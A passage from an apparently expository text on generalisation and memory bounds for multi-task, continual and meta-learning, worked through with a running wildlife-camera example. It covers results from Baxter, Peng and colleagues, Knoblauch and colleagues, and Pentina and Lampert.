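Baxter's argument needs enough examples of each task to tell how well a feature map serves it, but features can be learned from far fewer. For the linear features and linear classifiers described earlier, Aliakbarpour and colleagues prove that $k+2$ examples per task suffice to find good features, given enough tasks, and that $k+1$ do not. They assume that some feature map allows a perfect classifier for every task, but they assume nothing about the distribution of the inputs.

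The threshold arises because a linear classifier on $k$ features can produce any labelling of $k+1$ points in general position. So whatever features the learner tries, some classifier fits $k+1$ examples perfectly, and the examples carry no information about which features are right. With $k+2$ points, some labellings become impossible. The learner can then count, for each candidate feature map, the tasks whose samples no linear classifier fits perfectly, and choose the map with the lowest count.

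This turns the problem back into ordinary classification. Each task's sample of $k+2$ examples acts as one data point, each feature map acts as a yes-or-no rule ("some linear classifier fits this sample"), and the VC dimension of these rules controls how many tasks the learner needs. The difficulty is that a bad feature map may rarely get caught. If it is bad for a task, then a sample of roughly $k\ln(1/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$ examples will probably expose it, and some $k+2$ of those examples are enough to do so. But a random $k+2$ will usually be the wrong ones. This is why the number of tasks is exponential in $k$:

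$$t=dk^2\cdot O\!\left(\frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}\right)^{k+2}.$$

With 100 measurements, two features, an error of 0.1 and the hidden constant set to 1, that is about 112 million tasks of four examples each. For a single feature and a threshold whose direction is known, two examples per task are enough, and the number of tasks drops to the order of $d\ln(1/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon^2$, or about 23,000 with the same values.

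The exponential disappears when each task has on the order of $k\ln(1/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon^2$ examples. Aliakbarpour and colleagues then need about $dk^2/\varepsilon^4$ tasks, up to logarithms, and no longer have to assume that perfect classifiers exist. If the learner may carry over something other than a feature map from the given class, the number of tasks falls to $O(d)$. That is fewer than the $dk$ weights of the feature map, so the number of tasks need not be proportional to the number of feature weights, at least in this linear setting.

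The tiny samples are enough only for finding the features. The learner still needs around $k/\varepsilon^2$ examples at the new site to fit a final layer, and a working classifier for each old site requires at least on the order of $k/\varepsilon$ examples from that site. Relying on many tasks with few examples each doesn't suit the camera group in any case, because it has 10,000 photographs a week and very few weeks.

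### Tasks that do not come from one environment

Baxter's theorem does not depend on the order of the tasks. The empirical score is an average over $n$ sites, so visiting the snowfield before the forest changes neither the chosen space nor the bound. A learner that sees the tasks one at a time can use the theorem only if it keeps all the samples or has some other way of finding a space that does well on all the tasks.

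The theorem requires every site, including the next one, to be drawn independently from the same environment. Suppose the chosen features allow an error of 4% at sites without snow and 50% at sites with snow. In the first year one site in ten has snow, so the average error is 8.6%. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ the bound guarantees at most 18.6% for the environment, which holds. The group then starts moving north, and in the second year six sites in ten have snow, which raises the average error to 31.6%. Another thousand sites like those of the first year would only have made the engineer more certain of the 8.6%. If the group also uses earlier results to choose where to put the cameras next, $n$ sites may contain much less information than $n$ independent draws.

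Wang, Zhang and Vinayak (2025), in *Bridging Lifelong and Multi-Task Representation Learning via Algorithm and Complexity Measure*, drop the environment and let an adversary choose the sequence of tasks, provided that one feature map suits them all. At each new task, their learner draws a small sample, fits only a final layer on top of its current feature map, and checks whether the error is close to the lowest possible. If so, it moves on; otherwise it draws a larger sample, stores it, and refits the feature map to all the stored samples.

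The number of failures depends on a quantity called the *task-eluder dimension*. This is roughly the length of the longest sequence of tasks in which every task rules out some feature map that fitted all the tasks before it. When it is small, few tasks need the large sample, whatever the order. This guarantee differs in kind from Baxter's. It limits how many sites can need the large sample, but doesn't ensure that the next site will need only a small one. The learner finds out which sites need the large sample when it reaches them.

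The results depend on assumptions that the camera group would struggle to meet. The learner must be able to request more examples on demand. It must also know the lowest achievable error for each task, or an upper limit on it. Wang and colleagues give a reason why this requirement is hard to avoid. In a linear example with noise, no test with fewer than some multiple of $\sqrt d$ examples can reliably distinguish good features from useless ones. They also assume that all tasks have the same distribution of inputs and differ only in how the labels depend on them, but a move from forest to snowfield changes the photographs themselves. They expect the results to extend to inputs that vary in a well-behaved way.

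## Uniform-convergence proofs about tasks already learned, and the memory they need

Baxter's theorem for a fixed list of tasks gives each task its own classifier. The camera group may instead want a single classifier that works at every site the group has visited, without being told which site a photograph comes from. If the group still has the old photographs, sampling is the easy part, because each site's uniform-convergence bound still applies to the final classifier. The harder problems are knowing whether any classifier suits all the sites, finding it, and deciding what the learner must store along the way.

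### A set of solutions that shrinks

Peng, Giampouras and Vidal (2023), in *The Ideal Continual Learner*, define a learner that cannot forget, provided the tasks meet one condition. Let $\mathcal G_t$ be the set of models with the lowest possible training loss on task $t$. The condition, which I'll call the shared-minimiser assumption, is that at least one model belongs to all these sets. The learner starts with the set $\mathcal K_0$ of all models and at each task keeps the best of those that remain:

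$$\mathcal K_t=\arg\min_{w\in\mathcal K_{t-1}}\hat R_t(w).$$

Under the assumption, $\mathcal K_t$ is the intersection of $\mathcal G_1,\dots,\mathcal G_t$, so every model in $\mathcal K_t$ has the lowest possible training loss on every task so far.

For example, in a linear regression with three weights, the forest data might determine only that $w_1+w_2=2$. A learner that keeps one solution, say $(1,1,0)$, and then moves it as little as possible to satisfy the marsh data, $w_2+w_3=3$, ends at $(1,2,1)$. Its first two weights now add up to 3, so it no longer fits the forest data and has forgotten that task. The ideal learner keeps the whole plane of forest solutions. The marsh data narrow this plane to the line $(2-s,\,s,\,3-s)$, and if the snowfield data then require $w_1+w_3=1$, the only model left is $(0,2,1)$.

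The learner has to keep the whole set or equivalent information. If it had stored only part of the line, it might have discarded $(0,2,1)$ before the snowfield data arrived. Instead of the set, it could keep all the old data and the loss functions or, if the losses are convex and differentiable, the equations that set the gradient of each old loss to zero. For linear regression, Peng and colleagues store one solution and a basis for the directions in which the weights can still move without changing the fit to old tasks. This storage never grows, because a new task can only shrink the set or leave it unchanged.

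The basis can be very large at first. With 10,000 weights and 100 independent examples in the first task, it has 9,900 directions of 10,000 numbers each, or 99 million numbers, while storing the examples takes about one million. Once the data have determined every weight, a single model of 10,000 numbers is enough, however many tasks follow.

The solution sets of deep networks have no comparably simple description. Peng and colleagues call their learner "ideal" because nobody can yet build it in general, and they use it as a standard for practical methods. Orthogonal gradient descent, for example, changes the weights only in directions that leave the old predictions unchanged, and in linear regression it solves the ideal learner's problem.

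### What the samples guarantee

So far the argument concerns only training loss. To get to risk, Peng and colleagues assume that the weight vector has length at most $B$ and that moving the weights by some distance changes the loss by at most $L$ times that distance. For a model with $p$ weights and a sample of $m$ examples, the gap between risk and empirical risk is then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than

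$$\zeta(m,\delta)=O\!\left(LB\sqrt{\frac{p\,\ln m\,\ln(p/\delta)}{m}}\right)$$

for all models at once. If the samples have a shared minimiser, every model $w$ that the ideal learner retains after $T$ tasks satisfies

$$R_t(w)\le R_t^*+\zeta(m_t,\delta/T)\quad\text{for every task }t,$$

again with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $R_t^*$ is the lowest risk that any model can reach on task $t$.

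The number of tasks enters the bound only through $\delta/T$, inside a logarithm. Unlike in the theorem of Benavides-Prado and Riddle, the allowances do not add up along the sequence. To come within 0.1 of the lowest risk in a class of a million classifiers with 95% confidence, the same argument with Hoeffding's inequality shows that the group needs about 3,500 photographs for one site. For 52 sites, it needs about 4,300 per site.

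The number of weights raises the required sample size far more than the number of tasks does. With the hidden constant, $L$ and $B$ all set to 1, a network with a million weights needs about 41 billion photographs for an allowance of 0.1 with one site, and 51 billion per site with 52 sites. With the group's 10,000 photographs per site, the allowance is 138, even though the loss never exceeds 1. Peng and colleagues acknowledge the cause, which is that $m$ must be much larger than $p\ln p$.

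Even if one classifier is the best on both the forest and marsh distributions, chance differences between the photographs may leave no classifier that minimises the training loss on both samples. Peng and colleagues therefore relax the constraint, so that the training loss on each old task only has to stay within $\zeta$ of its minimum. They prove that some model then satisfies all the constraints with high probability, and that the solution has a guarantee of the same form as before. But $\zeta$ comes from the same formula. If it is 138, every network satisfies the constraint, so it no longer prevents the learner from forgetting the forest.

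### Replay

The relaxed learner needs old data to check its constraints. Replay uses old data more simply, by training on the new sample together with $s_t$ stored examples from each old task $t$. The objective adds up the average losses, one per task, so each task has the same weight whatever the size of its sample. If the distributions have a shared minimiser, Peng and colleagues prove that the resulting model satisfies

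$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(R_t(w)-R_t^*\big)\le\sum_{t<T}\zeta(s_t,\delta/T)+\zeta(m_T,\delta/T).$$

Researchers had disagreed about whether repeated training on a small memory leads to overfitting, a question that information-theoretic replay bounds also address. This theorem limits how much overfitting can occur on each old task. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the limit shrinks as $1/\sqrt{s_t}$, so halving it takes four times as many stored examples.

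Suppose the group keeps 500 photographs from each of 51 old sites and has 10,000 from the current one. For the class of a million classifiers, the allowance is 0.29 for each old site and 0.066 for the current one, or about 15 in total across all 52 sites. The theorem limits only this total, so a classifier could satisfy it while doing well at most sites and failing completely at several. The relaxed learner has a stronger guarantee because its excess is bounded at each site separately.

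Even for the average, 0.29 is needlessly high. The theorem adds up 52 gaps as if every site had an unlucky sample, but a lucky sample at one site partly cancels an unlucky one at another. Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the weighted average of all 35,500 photographs, with a union bound over the classifiers, lowers the bound on the average excess to 0.036. This calculation doesn't need a shared minimiser either. Without one, it compares the trained classifier with the single classifier that has the lowest average risk over the sites, which may be a poor compromise.

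Peng and colleagues add that, for a given number of stored examples, the bound is the same whichever ones the learner stores. This is right for examples chosen at random. If the engineer keeps the most difficult photographs, they are no longer an independent sample from the site, and the proof does not cover them. Selection might still help in practice, but Peng and colleagues cite experiments in which it did not reliably beat a random choice.

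### When no model suits every task

Without a shared solution, the ideal learner can fail badly. Suppose one forest example requires $w_1+w_2=2$ and one marsh example requires $w_1+w_2=6$. The two solution sets are parallel, so every forest solution fits the marsh equally badly. The learner restricts itself to forest solutions, so the marsh data don't change what it learns, and the squared error stays at 0 for the forest and 16 for the marsh. Replay that counts both examples equally would give $w_1+w_2=4$, with a squared error of 4 on each.

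Peng and colleagues describe a learner in this position as "obsessed with the past". If the group had visited the marsh first, the learner would have done worse on the forest instead. Orthogonal gradient descent and similar methods try to solve the same constrained problem, so they can fail in the same way. More data from the two sites would only confirm that the requirements conflict.

An engineer can often remove the conflict by giving the model the site label as an extra input, so that it can apply one rule in the forest and another in the marsh. But the class must contain such combined rules, which usually requires more weights, and each new conflict may require more again.

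### Finding the shared model

It may also be hard to tell whether a shared solution exists. Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020), in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-HARD*, describe a continual learner very generally, as a procedure that updates a model and some stored information after each task. A yes-or-no criterion, such as "training loss at most $\varepsilon$", determines which models are acceptable for a task. The learner is optimal if, for any sequence of tasks from a given set, its model after each task is acceptable for all the tasks so far.

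Knoblauch and colleagues show that such a learner could decide whether several sets have a common member. This problem is in general NP-complete, so optimal continual learning is NP-hard. An efficient method for it would also solve a large family of problems for which no known method is fast on every instance.

Suppose a model consists of 100 on/off switches, and each task specifies a position for three of them. The model passes the task if at least one of the three is in its specified position. Any single task is easy, since seven of the eight possible settings of those three switches pass it. Deciding whether some setting of all 100 switches passes several hundred such tasks together is an instance of 3-SAT, which is NP-complete. There is very little to learn from data in each task, so the difficulty comes from combining the tasks and has nothing to do with sample size.

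The shared-minimiser assumption guarantees that a common solution exists, which Peng and colleagues argue sidesteps the hardness, but that solution may remain just as hard to find. If a method could quickly find a setting of the switches whenever there is one, an engineer could run it on any list of tasks, stop it at its time limit and check its answer to determine whether a solution exists. Whether the assumption makes the problem easier therefore depends on the problem's structure. When there is a shared minimiser, minimising any positively weighted sum of the task losses finds it. This is a routine calculation for convex losses, such as squared error in linear regression, but generally not for a deep network.

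Knoblauch and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, an optimal learner needs what they call perfect memory of the past. They use this to explain why replay works better than methods that only penalise changes to important weights. They do not establish how fast the memory must grow with the number of tasks.

### Covering the weights with several small learners

In *Incorporating neuro-inspired adaptability for continual learning in artificial intelligence*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) divide the work among several small networks and combine their outputs. They borrow the idea from a part of the fruit fly's brain in which five compartments learn in parallel. They also bound the old-task risk of a learner that trains only on the new task's sample and so, unlike replay, needs no stored examples.

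The bound limits how far the average risk on the old tasks can exceed the lowest value that any model in the parameter space achieves. It has three parts. One is small if the training loss has a flat minimum, where moving the weights by up to a distance $b$ does little harm. The second is the average discrepancy between the new task and the old ones, and the third depends on sample size:

$$\max_{i\le K}\sqrt{\frac{d_i\ln(N/d_i)+\ln(2K/\delta)}{N}}+\sqrt{\frac{d\ln(N/d)+\ln(2/\delta)}{N}}.$$

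Here $N$ is the number of new examples, $d$ is the VC dimension of the whole parameter space, and $d_i$ is the VC dimension of the $i$-th of the $K$ smaller spaces that together make it up. The proof works by counting labellings, as VC proofs do. It has no prior or posterior, although Wang and colleagues call it a PAC-Bayes analysis.

The discrepancy is twice the largest difference, over classifiers in the class, between how often a classifier answers "yes" at one site and at the other. If some classifier in the class can tell snow from forest by the white background, the discrepancy is 2 and the bound is vacuous at any sample size. A small discrepancy doesn't ensure that a classifier good at one task is good at the other, because it doesn't depend on the photographs' labels. If the second task has the same photographs as the first with every label reversed, the discrepancy is zero, but a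 classifier that is perfect on the new task gets every old photograph wrong. The proof compares the two tasks using a single labelling rule, so the theorem can apply only to tasks with the same rule.

For $K=1$, the sample-size part is twice the second square root. It equals 0.43 with $d=100$, 10,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$. With five learners of $d_i=20$ it falls to 0.33, and Wang and colleagues conclude that using several learners tightens the bound.

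However, the proof doesn't use five. To make the small spaces cover the whole one, it sets

$$K=\left\lceil\left(\frac{D}{b}\right)^{P}\right\rceil,$$

where $D$ is the diameter of the parameter space and $P$ is the total number of weights. As with the grid that covered ten weights for Baxter's theorem, the size of the cover is exponential in the number of weights. With 100 weights and $D/b=10$, $K$ is $10^{100}$. If each $d_i$ is still 20, the sample-size part of the bound is 0.40, only slightly below the value for a single learner. With $D/b=1{,}000$ it is 0.50, which is worse.

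The learners also have to divide the $P$ weights among them, so there can be at most $P$ learners, but $(D/b)^P$ exceeds $P$ whenever $D$ is at least $2b$. The cover in the proof therefore cannot be the set of learners in the system. In their image-classification experiments, Wang and colleagues used five small networks with about as many weights in total as one large network, and adjusted how strongly each one forgot. This system clearly outperformed the single network, which is decent evidence for the design, but the covering argument doesn't explain the improvement.

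### A lower bound on memory

The memory bound by Binghui Peng and colleagues (not the Peng who worked on the Ideal Continual Learner) assumes away most of the difficulties in the earlier results. Some classifier in the class is perfect on every task, and the learner has unlimited computing time and can draw unlimited examples during each task. Only its memory between tasks is limited.

Let $k$ be the number of tasks and $d$ the VC dimension of the class. Let $b$ now stand for the number of bits needed to write down one input, and let $\varepsilon$ be the largest error rate that the final classifier may have on any task. A learner that passes through the tasks once must achieve this with probability at least 0.99. Binghui Peng and colleagues prove that for some classes every such learner needs memory of order

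$$\frac{kdb}{\varepsilon}$$

bits. (The exact statement has $k+1$ tasks and a class of VC dimension at most $2d$, with $\varepsilon\le0.01$ and $b$ at least a constant times $\ln(kd/\varepsilon)$.) The bound holds even for an *improper* learner, which may output any classifier, including one from outside the class. This matters because a neural network need not stay within the class that generated the labels.

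About $d/\varepsilon$ examples are enough to learn one task of this kind. Storing that many from each of the $k$ tasks takes about $kdb/\varepsilon$ bits, so this simplest form of replay is optimal in the worst case, up to logarithmic factors. Sauer's lemma implies that a single classifier from the class takes only about $db$ bits to write down. With 52 tasks and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the learner therefore needs on the order of 5,200 times as much memory as it would take to store the target classifier.

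In the proof, the learner's memory is a message that one person passes to another. The argument fails with only two people, because Alice could handle the first tasks and send Bob a classifier that fits them, in about $db$ bits. Bob could then answer from his own data where he has any and from Alice's classifier elsewhere. This combined rule makes no errors, but it may take an enormous amount of space to write down, and a real learner has to fit it into its memory. Binghui Peng and colleagues therefore add a third person, Charlie, who sees only Bob's message and has to label a test input.

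A simplified version of the proof, for short inputs and a fixed $\varepsilon$, shows why memory must grow as $kd$. With $k=50$ and $d=10$, the inputs form 50 blocks of 10 cells, and each cell has 500 numbered slots. Each classifier in the class is defined by one block and one slot in each of that block's cells. It labels those slots 1, the other slots in the block 0, and everything outside the block 1.

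1. Alice gets the first 50 tasks. Task $i$ consists of one random slot from each cell of block $i$, all with the label 1. She runs the learner on these tasks and sends its memory to Bob.
2. Bob gets the last task, which concerns one random block, say block 17. In each cell it has 250 slots with the label 0, and Alice's slot is never among them. Bob continues running the learner and sends its memory to Charlie.
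3. Charlie gets a slot from a random cell of block 17. With probability one half it is Alice's slot, and otherwise it is one of Bob's. He labels it with the learner's final classifier.

A learner that always answers 1 makes no mistakes up to the end of Alice's turn. Alice does not know which block will matter, so her message has to cover all 500 cells. If it is much shorter than 500 bits, it carries, on average, far less than one bit about the slot in each cell. Bob then knows little more than that Alice's slot is one of the 250 he has not seen. For Charlie to tell Alice's slot apart from Bob's, Bob has to describe which half of the cell's slots he has seen, and that takes on the order of 500 bits. So one of the two messages must have length of order $kd$, and both messages are states of the same memory.

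Longer inputs need a different construction, because with millions of slots per cell, Alice could divide the slots at random into 100 groups and send only the few bits that identify her slot's group, which is usually enough for Charlie. Binghui Peng and colleagues replace the single slot with a line of points on a finite grid. To recognise the line, Charlie needs a number of bits proportional to $b$. The factor $1/\varepsilon$ comes from spreading each task over about $1/(100\varepsilon)$ blocks, so that ignoring a whole block would make the average error too large.

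This construction relies on Charlie not knowing which task his input comes from. Alice's tasks contain only the label 1 and Bob's only the label 0, so if Charlie knew the task, he could answer perfectly without any other memory. More generally, a learner that knows the task at test time can store one classifier per task, in about $kdb$ bits, and avoid the factor $1/\varepsilon$. The camera group knows which site each photograph comes from as long as it keeps its records, so it may need less memory than the theorem implies.

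The bound also describes only the worst class. In the linear regression example, memory stops growing once the data have fixed all the weights. Binghui Peng and colleagues acknowledge that worst-case bounds often predict practical difficulty poorly, especially in machine learning. Still, the theorem rules out any general method that achieves such a guarantee for every class with much less memory, even with more labelled photographs each week.

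### Returning to old tasks

A learner that can go through the whole sequence several times needs much less memory. Binghui Peng and colleagues give an algorithm based on boosting, which trains several classifiers in turn, each concentrating on its predecessors' mistakes. In every pass, the learner estimates how much weight each task should have, given the earlier classifiers' errors. It keeps a small training set and randomly replaces members with examples from the current task, so that by the end of the pass the set is a fair sample of the reweighted tasks. It then fits a new classifier from the class to this set. After the last pass, it combines the classifiers from all passes by majority vote.

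The algorithm draws a fresh example, computes its weight from the stored classifiers, and keeps the example with a probability that depends on that weight, so it never has to store the weights of individual examples. A few inputs could have very large weights, which would make the sampling very slow, so the algorithm cuts off the largest weights and accepts a small additional error on each task.

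With $c$ passes, the memory needed is about $(k/\varepsilon)^{2/c}\cdot db$ bits, apart from logarithmic factors and powers of $c$. For 52 tasks and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the first factor is 5,200 with two passes, which is no better than storing everything in a single pass. It falls to 72 with four passes and 8.5 with eight. Once $c$ reaches $4\ln(k/\varepsilon)$, here 35 passes, the memory is close to what a single task requires. Those passes would take 35 years if the camera group needs a year for each, or about five weeks for a robot that follows the same route every day. Replaying stored data also simulates extra passes, but the stored data count towards the memory the algorithm was meant to save.

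The majority vote generally lies outside the original class, and the saving depends on this. A *proper* learner, whose final classifier must belong to the class, needs roughly $kdb/(c^3\varepsilon)$ bits for some classes, so additional passes reduce its memory by a factor of at most about $c^3$. The proof uses pointer chasing, a puzzle in which Alice and Bob each hold half of a chain of references and must consult each other at every step. The classifier that fits all the tasks encodes the chain, so a proper learner must work out the chain to write that classifier down.

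The gap between the two kinds of learner becomes large only with many tasks. For a million tasks, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and eight passes, the formulas give about 195,000 times $db$ for a proper learner and 100 times $db$ for the boosting algorithm. For 52 tasks they give 10 and 8.5 times $db$, a difference too small to be meaningful because both figures omit constants and logarithms.

With enough passes, the boosting algorithm needs about $(k+d)/\varepsilon$ examples in total, ignoring logarithmic factors, compared with $kd/\varepsilon$ for learning the tasks separately. For 52 tasks with $d=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, that is 6,200 examples instead of 52,000. To get this reduction with a single classifier for all the sites, the group must be able to return to every site dozens of times or pay for the storage, and it needs a practical way to fit a classifier from the class to each reweighted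 sample. The class must also contain a classifier that makes no errors at any of the sites.

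## PAC-Bayes proofs about tasks not yet seen

Photographs and classifiers from earlier sites help at a new site only if the learner can turn them into a starting point. Baxter's learner carries over a hypothesis space, while a PAC-Bayes learner carries over a prior, because McAllester's bound is tight when training ends close to where the prior put most of its probability. If the classifiers for the forest, the marsh and the snowfield all lie in one region of weight space, a prior centred on that region should keep the divergence between posterior and prior small at the fourth site too.

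The engineer cannot use McAllester's bound to pick this prior, because the bound holds only for a prior fixed before the sample arrives. Splitting the sample gets round that for a single task, but the next site has no sample to split. Pentina and Lampert therefore treat the prior the way PAC-Bayes theory treats a classifier, as something the learner draws at random from a distribution. The *hyperprior* $\mathcal P$ is a distribution over priors that the engineer fixes before the first task. After $n$ tasks, the learner replaces it with a *hyperposterior* $\mathcal Q$. At the next site, it draws a prior $P$ from $\mathcal Q$, trains on the new sample $S$ and ends with a posterior $Q(S,P)$ over classifiers. The transfer risk is

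$$R(\mathcal Q)=\mathbb E_{(t,S_t)}\,\mathbb E_{P\sim\mathcal Q}\big[R_t(Q(S_t,P))\big],$$

where the task $t$ comes from Baxter's environment. The learning procedure can be anything deterministic, provided it is the same at every site.

The computable counterpart, $\hat R(\mathcal Q)$, is the average training loss over the $n$ old sites when the learner starts from priors drawn from $\mathcal Q$. To evaluate a candidate $\mathcal Q$, the engineer must rerun the learner on every old sample, so in general the group has to keep all its photographs.

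### Two steps and two costs

The proof goes through $\tilde R(\mathcal Q)$, the average true risk at the $n$ observed sites. Both of its steps use the same lemma, which combines Hoeffding's inequality and the change from prior to posterior much as McAllester's proof does. Take a sum of $l$ independent terms, each of which can vary over a range $c$. For any $\lambda>0$ fixed in advance, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the sum falls short of its expectation by at most

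$$\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\ln\frac1\delta}{\lambda}+\frac{\lambda\,l\,c^2}{8}$$

for every posterior $\rho$ at once, where $\pi$ is the fixed reference distribution.

To get from new sites to observed ones, Pentina and Lampert treat a whole site, together with its sample, as one data point. The lemma then has $n$ terms with a range of $1/n$ each. They choose $\lambda=\sqrt n$ and spend half of $\delta$:

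$$R(\mathcal Q)\le\tilde R(\mathcal Q)+\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\Big(\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal Q\|\mathcal P)+\ln\frac2\delta+\frac18\Big).$$

To get from true risk to training loss at the observed sites, they apply the lemma to all $nm$ photographs. The reference distribution draws one prior from $\mathcal P$ and then $n$ classifiers from that prior. The learner's distribution draws a prior from $\mathcal Q$ and then one classifier from each site's posterior $Q_i$. The divergence between the two splits into $\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal Q\|\mathcal P)$ for the prior and a part $D_i$ for each site, which is the average of $\mathrm{KL}(Q_i\|P)$ over priors $P$ drawn from $\mathcal Q$. With $\lambda=n\sqrt m$,

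$$\tilde R(\mathcal Q)\le\hat R(\mathcal Q)+\frac{1}{n\sqrt m}\Big(\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal Q\|\mathcal P)+D_1+\dots+D_n+\ln\frac2\delta\Big)+\frac{1}{8\sqrt m}.$$

Adding the two inequalities gives the 2014 bound. The environment term, $\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal Q\|\mathcal P)$, measures how much the learner has adapted the prior to the sites it has seen. Each task term, $D_i$, measures how far the learner has moved from the prior to a classifier for site $i$.

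As the number of sites $n$ grows with the number of photographs per site $m$ fixed, the environment term vanishes from the bound, but the average task term divided by $\sqrt m$ remains. As $m$ grows with $n$ fixed, the task terms vanish and the environment term divided by $\sqrt n$ remains. Pentina and Lampert conclude that a learner can identify the environment by observing many tasks, but can't remove the uncertainty within each task this way.

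That remaining uncertainty comes from using training loss. Suppose the engineer trains on 900 photographs from each site and tests on another 100. The average test error is an unbiased estimate of the transfer risk of a learner given 900 photographs, and the lemma applies to it directly, treating each site as one data point. Only the environment term then remains in the bound, however few photographs each site has.

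### What the bound gives for 100 tasks

With 100 tasks of 1,000 examples each, an environment KL term of 20, a KL term of 10 per task and $\delta=0.05$, the environment term contributes $20/\sqrt{100}=2$ in the first step, and the remaining terms raise this to 2.38. The second step adds 0.33. The total of 2.71 makes the bound vacuous for a loss that never exceeds 1.

The cause is the choice of $\lambda$. The value $\sqrt n$ would be best only if $\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal Q\|\mathcal P)+\ln(2/\delta)$ equalled $1/8$, and $\ln(2/\delta)$ alone is at least 0.69. In general, the best $\lambda$ turns the first step's gap into

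$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal Q\|\mathcal P)+\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Here that means $\lambda=138$ instead of 10, which reduces the gap from 2.38 to 0.34. The same change in the second step reduces the gap there from 0.33 to 0.07. The engineer must fix $\lambda$ before seeing the data, but can list 20 values for each step and divide $\delta$ among them. This loosens the bound by about two percentage points if the list contains a value close to the best.

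Amit and Meir (2017), in *Meta-Learning by Adjusting Priors Based on Extended PAC-Bayes Theory*, get square roots by using McAllester's bound in both steps. Their result is

$$R(\mathcal Q)\le\hat R(\mathcal Q)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal Q\|\mathcal P)+D_i+\ln\frac{2nm_i}{\delta}}{2(m_i-1)}}+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal Q\|\mathcal P)+\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}}{2(n-1)}},$$

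where $m_i$ is the number of examples of task $i$. In the example, the two added terms are 0.15 and 0.38. The bound holds with each task's own sample size, but it charges the full environment cost of 20 to every task, whereas the 2014 proof shares one charge among all of them. With a well-chosen $\lambda$, the older proof therefore gives the smaller number.

When the training error is small, a square root is still wasteful. An error rate close to zero fluctuates much less from sample to sample than one near 50%, and Hoeffding's inequality ignores this. *Fast-rate* bounds measure the gap between training error $q$ and risk $p$ by the divergence between two biased coins,

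$$\mathrm{kl}(q\|p)=q\ln\frac qp+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

If a theorem limits this divergence to 0.01 and the training error is zero, the risk is at most 1.0%, whereas the square-root form only limits it to 7.1%. With a training error of 30%, the two limits are almost the same, at 36.7% and 37.1%. *Fast Rate Bounds for Multi-Task and Meta-Learning with Different Sample Sizes* (Zakerinia and Lampert, 2025) proves a bound of this type for new tasks. The engineer first uses one inequality to find the largest average risk it allows at the observed sites, then uses that number as the training error in a second inequality about the environment. When risks are small, the gap shrinks as $1/m+1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt m+1/\sqrt n$.

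With a training error of 4% at every site and the same divergences as before, the guarantees on transfer risk are:

| Bound | 100 tasks | 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Pentina and Lampert, $\lambda$ as published | 275% | 111% |
| The same proof with the best $\lambda$ | 46% | 22% |
| Amit and Meir | 57% | 32% |
| Zakerinia and Lampert | 41% | 16% |

Random guessing has a 50% error rate on balanced yes-or-no labels, so with 100 tasks even the best of these bounds is barely informative. The main obstacle is the small number of sites. In the fast-rate calculation, the average risk on the observed sites is at most 8.2%, and extending the bound to new sites adds the other 32 percentage points.

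The gap also depends on how the photographs are divided among sites. With the best $\lambda$ and the same divergences, 500,000 labelled photographs give a gap of 0.51 if they come from 50 sites and 0.35 if they come from 10,000. This comparison probably understates the advantage of more sites, because a learner with only 50 photographs per site would usually stay closer to its prior.

### Unequal samples

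Earlier fast-rate proofs covered only tasks with equal sample sizes. Suppose 99 camera sites supply 10,000 photographs each and one more supplies only 100. The standard-rate bounds depend on the harmonic mean of the sample sizes, which is about 5,000. Zakerinia and Lampert show that the usual fast-rate proof can give no better bound than if every site had supplied 100 photographs.

That proof needs an upper bound on the expected value of $e^{n\lambda\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat\mu\|\mu)}$, where $\mu$ is the true error rate and $\hat\mu$ is the average of the sites' training error rates. When $\mu$ is tiny, the probability of a single mistake among the 100 photographs is about $100\mu$, but one mistake raises the average enough to make the exponential grow roughly as $\mu^{-\lambda/100}$. For $\lambda$ above 100, the product of this probability and the exponential grows without bound as $\mu$ goes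 to zero.

Zakerinia and Lampert avoid this by giving each site its own divergence, weighted by its sample size. With $D_i$ again for the task costs, their inequality is

$$\sum_{i=1}^n m_i\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat R_i\|R_i)\le\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal Q\|\mathcal P)+\ln\frac1\delta+\sum_{i=1}^n\big(D_i+\ln(2\sqrt{m_i})\big).$$

If one site gets more and more photographs while the divergences on the right stay the same, its risk must approach its training error, whatever happens at the other sites. But the inequality is a single constraint on $n$ unknown risks, so finding the largest average it allows requires a numerical search. It also bounds each site's risk only loosely. In the example with 100 tasks, it would permit an error of 81% at one site if the others' risks equalled their training errors.

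When sites have different numbers of photographs, we must also choose which average error to bound. If the forest has 10,000 photographs and an error of 2%, and the snowfield has 100 and an error of 30%, the average error is 16% over sites but 2.3% over photographs. Zakerinia and Lampert prove bounds for both. The average over photographs suits a group that wants as few wrong labels as possible and expects future photographs to be spread across sites in the same way. A group that needs usable results from every habitat should use the average over sites. In the bounds Zakerinia and Lampert compute for neural networks on observed tasks, the fast-rate forms help noticeably only where the training error is low.

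### Learning where the prior should sit

The bound contains only quantities that the engineer can compute, so the learner can choose the hyperposterior by minimising it. For linear models, Pentina and Lampert take the prior to be a Gaussian of width 1 around a centre $w_P$. The hyperprior spreads this centre around zero with variance $\sigma$, and the hyperposterior spreads it around a learned point $w$ with variance 1. At each site, the learner runs ridge regression, which minimises the squared training error plus a penalty on the squared distance from $w_P$. Up to constants, minimising the bound then amounts to minimising

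$$\hat R(w)+\frac{1}{2\sigma}\Big(\frac1{\sqrt n}+\frac1{n\sqrt m}\Big)\|w\|^2+\frac{1}{2n\sqrt m}\sum_{i=1}^n\|w_i-w\|^2,$$

where $w_i$ is the solution for site $i$ when training starts from $w$. The last term pulls the centre towards the sites' solutions, and the middle term holds it near zero until there are enough sites to justify moving it. Engineers had long penalised the distance to an average of earlier solutions. Here the bound determines the centre and the strength of the pull.

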